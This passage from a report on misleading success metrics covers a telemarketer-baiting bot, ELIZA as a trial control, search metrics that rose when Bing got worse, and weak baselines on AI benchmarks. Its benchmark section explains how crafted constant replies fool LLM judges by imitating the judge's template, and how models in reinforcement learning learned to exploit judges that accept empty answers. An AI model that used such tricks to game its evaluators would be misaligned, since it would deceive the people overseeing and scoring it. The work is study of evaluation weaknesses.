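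Lenny's lines sometimes don't fit the conversation. One telemarketer asked him about a security system, didn't accept his enthusiastic yes, and kept repeating the question. Sahin and colleagues call such cases very rare, but an operator choosing calls for YouTube may well have left out the ones where Lenny failed. Scammers also stayed on the line for significantly less time than telemarketers or fundraisers, and 89% of them hung up without a proper goodbye. All the technical-support scammers did so, probably because they need the other person to follow instructions and Lenny never does.

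Lenny's fixed lines seem to work because their designer could predict roughly what callers would say. The fixed message about a broadband outage in the earlier example works for the same reason. This explanation is plausible but untested. Sahin and colleagues analysed only the openings of calls in detail and did not try, for instance, playing the recordings in a different order.

### Call length as a measure of success

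For Lenny, the time a caller spends on the line is the intended outcome, or very close to it. Sahin and colleagues put the cost of overseas call-centre staff at 15 to 20 cents a minute. The 4,094 longer calls took up more than 385 hours, which at that rate cost the call centres about $3,500 to $4,600, plus whatever the staff would have earned by calling other people. Two of the callers who recognised the recording pointed out that they were still getting paid, at their employers' expense.

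A support line could log the same number, but a customer who spent ten minutes with Lenny would have learned nothing. Call length measures the time taken from callers, not the help given to them. Lenny's 27 exchanges would also look excellent to a company that targeted turns per session. A person taking the same calls would probably score far worse, since more than 90% of people in a survey cited by Sahin and colleagues did not hear telemarketers out.

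Even for Lenny, whether a long call is a good result depends on the user's goal. It may work against a user who hopes for fewer unwanted calls. Sahin and colleagues note that the spammer may mark the number as belonging to a promising customer and call more often.

### ELIZA as the comparison in trials of MYLO

Researchers have also used ELIZA to test whether a more elaborate chatbot helps people. Manage Your Life Online (MYLO), a self-help program from the University of Manchester, looks for key terms in what users type and asks questions meant to help them see a problem differently. Gaffney, Mansell and colleagues reported the first trial in *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2013). They randomly assigned 48 students to discuss a current problem with either MYLO or ELIZA. Distress, depression, anxiety and stress fell in both groups. Students found MYLO more helpful than ELIZA and reported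 more progress on their problem, but the researchers concluded that MYLO's efficacy remained unclear.

Two larger trials followed. Bird, Mansell and colleagues ran theirs online with students and staff at two British universities (*Manage Your Life Online*, 2018). Bennion, Hardy and colleagues recruited 112 people aged 51 to 90 and gave both programs the same visual layout so that only the conversation would differ (*Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, 2020). Participants in both trials rated their distress about the problem from 0 to 10.

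| | Bird: MYLO | Bird: ELIZA | Bennion: MYLO | Bennion: ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 85 | 86 | 47 | 47 |
| Average minutes of use | 13 | 5 | 24 | 15 |
| Distress before | 6.42 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Distress just after | 5.12 | 5.47 | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Distress two weeks later | 4.29 | 4.78 | 3.21 | 4.23 |

Bird and colleagues found no significant difference in distress between the groups. Only 67 of their 171 participants answered the two-week questionnaire, and the researchers carried forward the previous rating for the rest. Bennion and colleagues found no significant difference overall or just after the session, but a borderline one in MYLO's favour two weeks later. Their participants reported similar progress on their problems with either program. They rated MYLO more helpful, but just after the session they gave both programs low average ratings, 2.9 out of 10 for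 MYLO and 1.4 for ELIZA.

In the trial by Bird and colleagues, distress fell by 1.30 points in a single session with MYLO, which would have looked like a success without ELIZA for comparison. Distress fell by 0.87 points with ELIZA, so about two-thirds of the improvement can be explained without MYLO's special questions. The comparison can't show what caused that two-thirds. People tend to sign up for a study like this when a problem is at its worst, so their distress might have fallen anyway. Expecting a program to help may also reduce distress. Dawn reports an experiment in which researchers told more than 300 people different things about a mental-health chatbot before they used it, and describes the result as a version of the placebo effect.

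A third group with no program would have helped to separate these explanations. If distress in that group had also fallen by 0.87 points, the trial would have given no evidence that ELIZA had any effect. If distress had stayed level, ELIZA would have provided about two-thirds of MYLO's benefit, and the trial would have been evidence that a nearly trivial program can help. Both sets of researchers recommend including such a group in future trials.

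These results also do not show that MYLO and ELIZA are equally good, because a small real advantage for MYLO could easily have gone undetected. The pilot suggested that MYLO's advantage in reducing distress was about 0.31 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two averages needs about 163 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With 85 per group the chance is about one in two, and with 47 it is about one in three.

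The trials also allow a rare comparison of engagement with an outcome. In the trial by Bird and colleagues, people used MYLO for more than twice as long as ELIZA, a nearly trivial system, but there was no detectable difference in distress. Longer use was associated with higher ratings of helpfulness, so time spent may reflect how much people liked the program. A company that logged only minutes would have judged MYLO clearly better.

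### Other uses of weak chatbots as controls

Researchers running Turing tests have used ELIZA to check that their judges can tell a person from a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the human. A system passes if judges can't reliably identify the human, meaning they pick the system about half the time or more. Judges who were just guessing would also pick the system half the time, but these judges picked ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time, so they were not guessing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) had set the condition in advance that GPT-4 could pass only if ELIZA failed.

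The same control can show where a test stops distinguishing stronger systems from weaker ones. With minimal instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o won 21% of its games, about the same as the 1960s program ELIZA, while GPT-4.5 won 73% when told to act like a young, introverted person who uses slang. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA at almost anything else, so a low win rate is poor evidence of a model's abilities. One judge in the 2025 experiment was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human because the actual human had seemed too hostile. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA beat GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4 with different instructions.

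Trials of mental-health chatbots often use a weaker comparison. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, the control group was on a waiting list, according to The Mental Elf, a site that reviews mental-health research. Such a trial can show that people do better with the chatbot than with nothing, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of having something to talk to. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People*, a December 2025 study of the chatbot MYLO, followed a series of users without a control group. One of them felt worse because MYLO only asks questions instead of giving advice.

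*Chatbot-Delivered Stage of Change–Tailored Web-Based Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* describes a Hong Kong trial with the closest recent design to a trivial control. The researchers plan to assign inactive people aged 65 or over to one of two chatbots for 12 weeks. One measures how ready each person is to exercise and tailors its weekly material to the result, while the other delivers standard material without measuring readiness. If the first group ends up more active, the researchers can credit the tailoring, since both groups will have had a chatbot for the same length of time.

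## Search engines that gained queries and revenue by getting worse, 2009 to 2016

Search engines decide thousands of changes using counts similar to Lenny's call lengths, though nobody used Lenny's to choose between products. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and teams on many projects had incentives to raise them, so the bug counted as a large improvement by those measures.

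The bug created something like an accidental degradation test, in which a product is made worse to see whether a metric falls, but both metrics rose. The buggy version was not a trivial system, since it presumably still responded to what people typed.

A search page shows ads and the ordinary results that the ranking algorithm picks. When the ordinary results get worse, people who don't find what they want reword the query and search again, so the number of queries goes up. The ads, though no better than before, now compare well with the links around them, so more people click on them and revenue goes up. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while before customers start going elsewhere.

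### Users, sessions and queries

Bing's query share was its own distinct queries in a month divided by those of all search engines. (If a user repeated a query within half an hour, the two counted as one.) Bing could easily count only its own queries, so Kohavi and colleagues split that number into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

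Users per month can't be the measure in an A/B test, because the experimenter decides how many users see each version. If the group sizes differ much from the plan, the likely cause is a bug.

Queries per session responds to changes in the product, but its direction is ambiguous. It rises when people have to rephrase a question three times, and it falls when, after one attempt, they either find the answer or give up. Kohavi and colleagues would minimise it provided the user completes the task, but search logs don't record task completion.

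The remaining metric is sessions per user. Bing made it a key part of its "overall evaluation criterion", the measure used to decide whether a change goes ahead, because satisfied users should come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred tasks per user, but they had no good way to tell where one task stopped and another began.

Total queries can stay almost level even when a worse search engine makes people use it less often. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20. A bug raises queries per session to 2.2 and the monthly total to 22. If the user loses patience and comes back only nine times the next month, the total is still 19.8. Sessions have to fall by about 9% to cancel out a 10% rise in queries per session, and by about 23% to cancel out a 30% rise in revenue per session.

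Sessions per user also depends on the assumption that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Dmitriev and Wu note that if people's need for web search is constant, a change in this metric means Bing has won searches from a competitor or lost them to one. For a support bot, the same count would be closer to a repeat-contact rate.

*Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test of adding extra links to ads. The criterion was to raise revenue per user without harming key engagement metrics, which served as counter-metrics. The links raised revenue and would have passed a test judged on that alone, but they made the user metrics worse, probably because they took up space on the page. Bing then showed fewer ads per query to compensate, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

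Google's managers faced the same conflict in 2019, when the company planned a goal of 2% more commercial queries. In a February email thread with Ben Gomes and other search managers, later an exhibit in an antitrust trial, Shashi Thakur pointed out that helping people finish faster could reduce queries in the short term, even if it led to more use later. The search team wanted to count "journeys" per daily user instead. Search Engine Land quotes another message, in which Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise queries in "user negative ways", such as turning off spelling correction. Gomes testified that Google would never do this. Gizmodo reports that the message was a draft Gomes never sent, and that he and the head of advertising agreed after a meeting to replace queries with a metric for groups of queries. This metric is close to the task count that Kohavi and colleagues had wanted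 seven years earlier.

### A deliberately worse ranking

The Bing bug was an accident, and Kohavi and colleagues report only its two main results. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) deliberately made search results worse and tracked the effects. The experiment ran for 47 days from January to March 2011, with 2.2 million US users randomly split into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the normal ranking, and the other got an older algorithm with a simpler model, which scored about three points lower on NDCG, a measure of how well a ranking matches human judgements of relevance.

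Nearly every query had at least one different result in its top ten, though many kept the same top three. The older ranking did badly on "yahoo email". It listed Yahoo's home page first, then a how-to article and a Wikipedia entry, while the normal ranking put the right page first.

| Measure | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries per session | 3.66 against 3.57 on day one, a significant rise of 2.5% | about 1% higher for the rest of the first two weeks |
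| Sessions per user (running total) | higher for three days | significantly lower after almost two weeks |
| Active days per user | not reported | 4.500 against 4.515 over the whole test, a fall of 0.335% |

(Song and colleagues rescaled their absolute figures to protect company data, so the comparisons matter more than the levels.)

The fall in active days is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). The time between a user's first and last active day was about the same in both groups, at around 11 days. People were using the search engine slightly less often, with no sign that more of them had left for good.

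The average over 2.2 million people understates the effect of bad results on those who saw them, because most users look only at the top three results, and these often hadn't changed. Song and colleagues therefore had human judges grade results and found about 450 queries for which the older algorithm's top three were much worse. They then selected users who first typed one of these queries after the third week, 5,134 in the degraded group and 5,287 in the normal group. The two sets of users had behaved alike until they typed such a query. Afterwards, sessions per user in the degraded group fell by about 5% within days and by 20% at the worst point.

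For six or seven days, the same people typed more and longer queries than the comparison group, as they tried to get the answer by rephrasing. In the following weeks they typed fewer. They also shifted toward queries that are easier for a search engine to answer. "Navigational" queries, where the user just wants a known site such as Facebook, rose from around 40% of the total to as much as 64%. Song and colleagues conclude that users first put in more effort and then gradually lost confidence.

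The click rate was similarly misleading. The share of queries that led to a click fell in the first week after the bad results, then returned to about normal because people had switched to queries that almost any search engine can answer. Someone who looked only at the later rate might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

### What a short test would have concluded

A team with a target for queries would have seen a statistically significant gain on the first day, while one tracking sessions per user would have seen a small gain after three days and nothing conclusive after a week. Song and colleagues advise against celebrating early and recommend running such tests for at least two weeks. But *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less, so a typical test might end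 just as the harm became visible.

The three-day rise in sessions may have been noise. Song and colleagues call the early increase in engagement significant in their conclusion, but they report that the running total for sessions per user did not reach significance until almost two weeks in, when it was falling. Kohavi and colleagues show how easily early results mislead with a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups saw the same product. In the graph, a negative effect seems to climb steadily towards zero over four days. The safer reading of Song and colleagues' experiment is that a few days of data could not show that people would come back less. The experiment is weaker evidence that bad results make people come back more at first.

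Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise, either. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

A test gains users as it runs, which shrinks the margin of error. But the standard deviation of sessions per user also grows faster than the mean, which nearly cancels that effect. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin changed by less than 10% over 31 days. If the same held in Song's test, the fall became significant because the effect grew, not simply because more data came in.

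Detecting small effects on a metric like active days therefore takes more users per day. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.12% on active days in Song's test. If its users varied as much, a company with a hundredth of the users would have a standard error ten times as large and could detect only falls of about 2.3% or more. Most companies that run a chatbot could not have detected the fall that Song and colleagues found, which was a seventh of that size.

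The damage can also outlast the experiment. After a 47-day test, possibly the same one, Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking both groups with the change switched off. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to fade. In another case, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered after three months. Bing reused the same groups of users for later experiments, so a leftover effect could make an unrelated change look good or bad.

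Some measures did react to the bad ranking at once, including the share of queries that led to a long click, which dropped. Song and colleagues also trained a model on three weeks of a user's behaviour to predict whether sessions would rise in the fourth. It did little better than chance with past session counts alone, but was right 72% of the time with all 60 features. Click features contributed much of the predictive power, while past session counts were not among the 15 most useful features. A measure of whether people found something therefore predicted their future visits better than a count of their past visits.

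Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer, set up experiments on how search quality affects use. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025, he objected to a court's interpretation of those experiments and wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. He added that short-term and long-term measures of use can move in opposite directions, and that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative.

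### Good abandonment

Counting clicks as success misses good abandonment, where users don't click because the results page already contains the answer. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) introduced the concept in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* and tried to measure how often it happens. They defined an abandoned query as one with no click and no further query within 24 hours. Researchers had generally treated such queries as failures.

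They drew 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's logs for a week in autumn 2008 and judged from the wording alone whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. "Weather New York, NY" qualified, and so did "taxi fare nyc from la guardia". "Free ringtones" did not, because the user wants a download. Counting the doubtful cases as well, these are the shares of abandoned queries that a results page could have answered:

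| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds. Li and colleagues then looked at the pages Google returned, which they judged to have clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the mobile cases and 56% of the PC ones. The taxi fare was one of the failures. Averaged over the three countries, roughly 32% of abandoned mobile queries and 14% of abandoned PC queries were likely or possible successes.

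The figures depend on the researchers' guesses about what users wanted and whether they got it, because nobody asked the users. Even so, the finding makes it hard to defend counting every abandoned query as a failure, or every one as a success. The same problem arises when users go silent after a support chat.

Later researchers tried to separate the two cases automatically. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, describe predicting good abandonment as a hard problem, which earlier studies had attempted only offline. They aimed to build it into the measures of success.

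### Scoring metrics against labelled experiments

By the mid-2010s Bing had many candidate metrics, each with a plausible argument behind it. Dmitriev and Wu describe a way to compare them using a library of more than 100 past Bing experiments, each labeled by whether the change had been good or bad for users. An analyst could calculate a new metric for all of these experiments and see how often the result matched the label.

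The scoring starts from each experiment's t-statistic, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A value above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant.

- Sensitivity is the average size of the t-statistic, ignoring its sign. A simpler version is the share of experiments in which the metric moved significantly.
- Label agreement is the share of all experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the direction of the label. For some metrics, such as page load time, lower is better, so the formula takes whichever direction fits the labels more often.

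Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user had the lowest label agreement. It hardly ever moved, because few changes are strong enough to alter how often people search within a couple of weeks, and an experiment in which it doesn't move significantly can't count as an agreement. The low agreement therefore doesn't mean that Kohavi and colleagues were wrong to value the metric. It can point in the right direction but move too rarely to be of much use for everyday decisions.

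The finding that better results usually mean fewer queries also comes from the library. The click rate on ads likewise agreed with the labels better when a fall counted as good. The Bing bug fits a wider pattern in the library, where changes that were bad for users tended to come with more queries and more ad clicks. The best simple metric was the click rate on ordinary web results, though Bing's undisclosed measures of success did better.

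Small changes to a metric's definition could matter a lot. "Time to click" measures how long a user takes to first click a result. When Dmitriev and Wu counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, sensitivity almost doubled and label agreement tripled. When the two versions moved significantly in opposite directions, the new version was right. Changing the 30-second threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference to any of five metrics.

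The test from the start of this report can expose a weakness in label agreement. A metric that moved significantly in all of 100 experiments, but in a direction chosen by coin toss, would match about half the labels. Because the formula picks the better direction afterwards, the metric's average score would be about 0.54. If sessions per user moved significantly in only four experiments and was right every time, it would score 0.04, so label agreement alone would rank the random metric higher. Dmitriev and Wu also describe a version that subtracts disagreements, which would expose the random metric because it would be right about 54 times and wrong about 46. They mostly use the simple version, because disagreements usually have known causes and analysts can spot problems using other metrics. That is reasonable for people who examine individual experiments, as Bing's analysts did, but risky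 for anyone who copies only the formula.

To label each Bing experiment, its owner and a panel of analysts reviewed it together, using user studies, feedback and any other available data alongside the metrics. Dmitriev and Wu call this process slow and expensive. But if Bing had labelled an experiment "good" because the existing metrics went up, those metrics would have agreed with the labels by construction, and a better metric would have looked wrong wherever it differed from them. Release decisions would also have been poor labels, because the company ran some experiments only to learn about users, released some changes that users never noticed, and held back early versions of good ideas.

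The labelled library reduces the circularity but doesn't remove all bias. The panel still saw the existing metrics, which may have influenced its judgement. People also chose the experiments because they were interesting, and included cases where the current metrics failed, so the library doesn't represent Bing's ordinary work. Dmitriev and Wu advise analysts to repeat their tests on a random sample of recent experiments. But the panel labelled only the hand-picked library, so a random sample can show that a metric is sensitive but not that it is right. The random sample also excludes experiments with implausible results, such as a doubling of revenue, because these usually come from a faulty set-up. This rule might exclude a severe enough version of the 2012 bug, whereas the hand-picked library includes known bugs that harmed users.

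### Short-term proxies for long-term outcomes

Since then, much of the research has concerned proxy metrics, short-term measures that stand in for an outcome months away. One approach, the "surrogate index", predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term metrics. Companies often fit the index to records of ordinary use, in which people who search a lot this week are more likely to be active in six months, mainly because they are habitual searchers. An index fitted to this pattern could wrongly predict long-term growth from the Bing bug, because it would treat the bug's extra queries like those of loyal users.

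Sigerson and colleagues, who report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, expect this kind of bias. A 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora varied the number of ads listeners heard. Several methods that relied on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign.

The alternative is to learn from past experiments, as Bing did. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method that uses past A/B tests to find the weighted combination of short-term metrics that serves as the best proxy. *PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable if its effects correlate with long-term effects across experiments, it usually leads to the same release decision as the long-term metric, and both of these hold for every group of users. The last condition matters because a proxy can work on average but fail for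 one group.

Past experiments can also mislead. If one group happens to have keener users, its short-term and long-term numbers will both be high, and the proxy will seem to predict the outcome even when the product change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that reshuffling users into fake experiments with no real effects still produces strong relationships between metrics. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other, so that the same chance differences between users don't affect both measurements.

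The experts largely agreed that complicated proxies seldom do much better than the short-term value of the long-term metric itself. They also thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues had found no Bing experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction because users got used to a feature or tired of it.

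The exceptions, however, include changes to the quality or relevance of content, and degrading a search engine or using a help-pages bot is a change of that kind. Sigerson and colleagues list several exceptions besides Song's experiment.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait | activity up on most measures after a month | activity down after two years |
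| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | time spent down at first | time spent up after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time up after three months |

A company that judged these changes by early engagement would have got all three wrong. The experts suspect that published work exaggerates how often reversals happen, because reversals make better stories, but they also say there is little systematic public evidence. Long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to stop the obviously bad ones early, so there is less data on how harm develops. The Netflix figure averages over many kinds of change, so it offers limited reassurance to someone testing a change in quality.

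A proxy can also stop working once a team optimizes for it, in line with Goodhart's law. One participant gave the example of a company whose past experiments show that users active on day 7 are usually active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a proxy without running at least some long experiments.

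Most of this research treats continued use or revenue as the long-term outcome, and the authors suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions. Such a company could compare a week's use with six months' use to see whether people stay, but it would still need something like Bing's labels to find out whether the chatbot helped them.

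## Constant answers and idle agents that scored well on AI benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

AI benchmarks usually have a record of a right answer, or at least a good one, for every test item, which deflection logs lack. Trivial systems have still matched or beaten real ones on several benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks did a poor job of checking answers against the record, and others included tasks that a system could pass by doing nothing.

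### Word overlap in the ConvAI2 contest

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. Each of the 23 teams built a bot that received a short profile of a person (someone who likes skiing and hates Mexican food, for example) and had to play that person while getting to know a stranger. The organisers had paid people to hold the same kind of conversation with each other, and they kept about 1,000 of these dialogues hidden as a test. They compared each bot's reply at every turn with what the person had written.

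One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the bot's words that also appear in the person's reply, and recall is the share of the person's words that also appear in the bot's.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The winning team, Hugging Face, scored 19.5 out of 100. During the contest, the organisers discovered that a bot that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would score 19.6. They had built this reply from several frequent words in the training data. On a second set of dialogues, the bot scored 20.5 and Hugging Face scored 19.1.

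The constant reply can earn points by sharing common words with the recorded reply. Suppose a stranger asks "what do you do for fun" and the recorded reply is "i like to ski every winter". The constant reply shares "i", "like" and "to" with it, so precision is 3 ÷ 9, recall is 3 ÷ 6, and F1 is 0.40. A relevant answer such as "skiing mostly when there is snow" scores zero because it shares no words with the recorded reply.

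F1 ignores word order and counts "to" as much as "ski". In small talk, people can reply to the same remark in many sensible ways, so a bot has little chance of guessing which content words a particular person chose. But most replies contain a few of the same short words, so a bot that uses those words scores a little almost every time. If the recorded reply has 11 words, two matches give an F1 of 0.20.

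The organisers ranked each team by its best placing on any of three automatic measures, and the top seven qualified for the round with human judges. A team that entered the constant reply would have come first on F1 and so tied with Hugging Face for first place overall.

Another of the three measures had a much lower floor score. The bot had to pick the person's reply from a list that also contained 19 random replies from the dataset. A system that ignored the conversation would be right about 5% of the time. The Hugging Face bot was right 80.7% of the time, for a skill score of (80.7 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5), or 0.80. Its skill score on F1 is just below zero, even though it could plainly make use of a conversation, much as Finley could forecast tornadoes.

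The list test wasn't a good guide to which bot people would enjoy, even though it had a low floor. Human judges liked Lost in Conversation best and Hugging Face second best. Lost in Conversation won the grand prize, though it picked the right reply only 17.1% of the time and came third on F1. Dinan and colleagues think the automatic measures missed things that matter over a whole conversation, such as the balance between asking and answering questions.

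Another test added the other speaker's last message to the list of 20 possible replies. Most bots' scores fell, even though a bot should almost never repeat what it has just heard. This suggests that the bots had been choosing replies partly for the words they shared with that message.

### Fixed replies and LLM judges

An LLM judge could mark "skiing mostly when there is snow" as answering the question, and using one costs much less than asking people. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark with an LLM judge, has 805 instructions. For each, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The main result is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

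Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this judge with "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. They used ChatGPT to write dozens of persuasive replies, some of which included praise for their own accuracy or a request for a high rating. These replies won less than 1% of their comparisons, so by this test the judge uses the instruction.

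The researchers then built a constant reply to mislead the judge. It imitates the layout of the template that presents the answers, so the judge treats part of the reply as part of the template and misidentifies what it is comparing. The researchers raised the win rate further with an automated search for text to add to the reply. The search didn't use the benchmark's own instructions, and the reply contains nothing that would help a user.

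| Benchmark | Plain constant replies | Crafted constant reply | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | under 1% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | not reported | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | not reported | 9.55 | 8.96 |

For most purposes, the relevant floor on AlpacaEval is the score for plain constant replies, which is close to zero. A model that writes ordinary answers can't benefit from the crafted reply, and anyone who opens the file of answers can see whether a model used it. The crafted reply's score of 86.5%, which no verified model on the leaderboard exceeded, matters when someone has a reason to cheat, or when a company trains a system on the judge's verdicts and the system might learn a similar trick by itself.

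AlpacaEval's designers had already added the length adjustment to address a known weakness. The adjustment favoured the crafted reply because the reply is short. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, nearly ten points below its adjusted rate.

Zheng and colleagues tried two further defences. The first was to rewrite the judge's form in several ways, as a benchmark could do to publish paraphrases while keeping the real form secret. A reply tuned on the paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time on the real form with a smaller judge from Meta's Llama 3 family. The second was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. When it was loose enough to accept all of GPT-4's normal answers, it also accepted a version of the crafted reply that won 76.8% of the time.

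More capable judges aren't necessarily harder to fool. Without the automated search, the crafted reply had a win rate of 76.8% with GPT-4 as the judge but only 2.9% and 0.4% with two Llama 3 models, possibly because those models are worse at following instructions, including the false ones in the reply. With the search, its win rate was about 95% with both Llama 3 judges.

These failures occurred even though the judges agree well with people. On about 650 comparisons that four people had each rated, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view 69.2% of the time, against 65.7% for an individual human. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.98 between the length-controlled ranking and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. That correlation covers only the ranked models, whose answers were all attempts at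 the question, so it doesn't predict how the judge will score an answer unlike any of theirs.

### Near-empty answers

Some judges have a simpler weakness and accept mere openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", as correct answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones. An LLM judge set the reward by comparing each answer with a correct reference answer. The training collapsed, and the model ended up producing little more than these openers, which the judge kept marking as correct.

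The researchers then gave ten such replies to a range of judges. The table shows how often five general-purpose models accepted them as correct on one set of questions covering many subjects.

| Constant reply | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 49.7% | 76.8% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ":" | 49.2% | 77.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0% | 73.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
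| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 70.5% | 59.8% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Average of all ten replies | 51.4% | 66.2% | 10.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Each percentage is the score that a trivial system would get from that judge. If the Llama judge marked a real model right on 80% of these questions, the skill score would be (80 − 77.2) ÷ (100 − 77.2), or 0.12, with the score for ":" as the floor. With Claude as the judge and a floor of 4.1%, the same 80% would give 0.79. The formula is only a rough guide here, because a judge that accepts a colon may still reject a definite wrong answer.

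Specialised judges generally did better, but one accepted a single space as the answer to 66.8% of the problems in a school mathematics set. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict, or taking the majority of several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Giving the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, helped a lot.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a more resistant judge in two sizes. They cut 20,000 model answers off after the first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Both versions almost never accepted the ten test replies, none of which appeared in the new data, although the larger one still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of questions in one set. The smaller version's verdicts matched human ones with a kappa of 0.90, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

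### When training finds the flaw

A judge's acceptance rate doesn't settle whether a model in training will discover the flaw, because the model must also happen to produce the empty answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured both. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge's verdict as the only reward and 256 answers in each training step. For each of 14 empty patterns they calculated its "exposure", the expected number of rewarded answers per step at the start of training:

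exposure = 256 × share of answers that fit the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

If the model writes "{" in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is 2.3. If the model writes "Thought process:" in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, the exposure is 4.1. Lyu and colleagues would expect the model to exploit "Thought process:" first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

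The main experiment had 36 training runs, and in 12 of them the model came to exploit a pattern. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. The model did not come to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs.

The researchers had to fine-tune the model on empty patterns to get this result. Without this fine-tuning, it gave an empty answer only 19 times in 174,760, and three runs from that starting point showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In the other runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were empty patterns. Six later runs used only 3% to 3.8%, and exposure again identified the right pattern each time. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the model rarely earns a reward legitimately and an accepted empty answer stands out. The danger is therefore smaller than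 the acceptance rates alone suggest, at least for short training runs with a model that seldom gives empty answers.

Judges still differ widely. Of the seven that Lyu and colleagues tested, one accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and a 2026 model from the Qwen family accepted essentially only one pattern. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how often it accepted these patterns. R1-Distill-Verifier had an accuracy of 0.979 and accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was trained from had an accuracy of 0.933 and accepted "{" on 13%. A company that uses an LLM judge to decide whether its support bot resolved a request therefore needs to test that judge with empty and constant replies, even if the judge agrees well with staff on real conversations.

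### An airline agent that does nothing

Checking what an agent did rather than what it wrote avoids some of these problems. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (tau-bench) in June 2024. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent under test talks to the customer, uses software tools to search and edit a simulated database, and must follow the airline's written rules. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the state it should be in.

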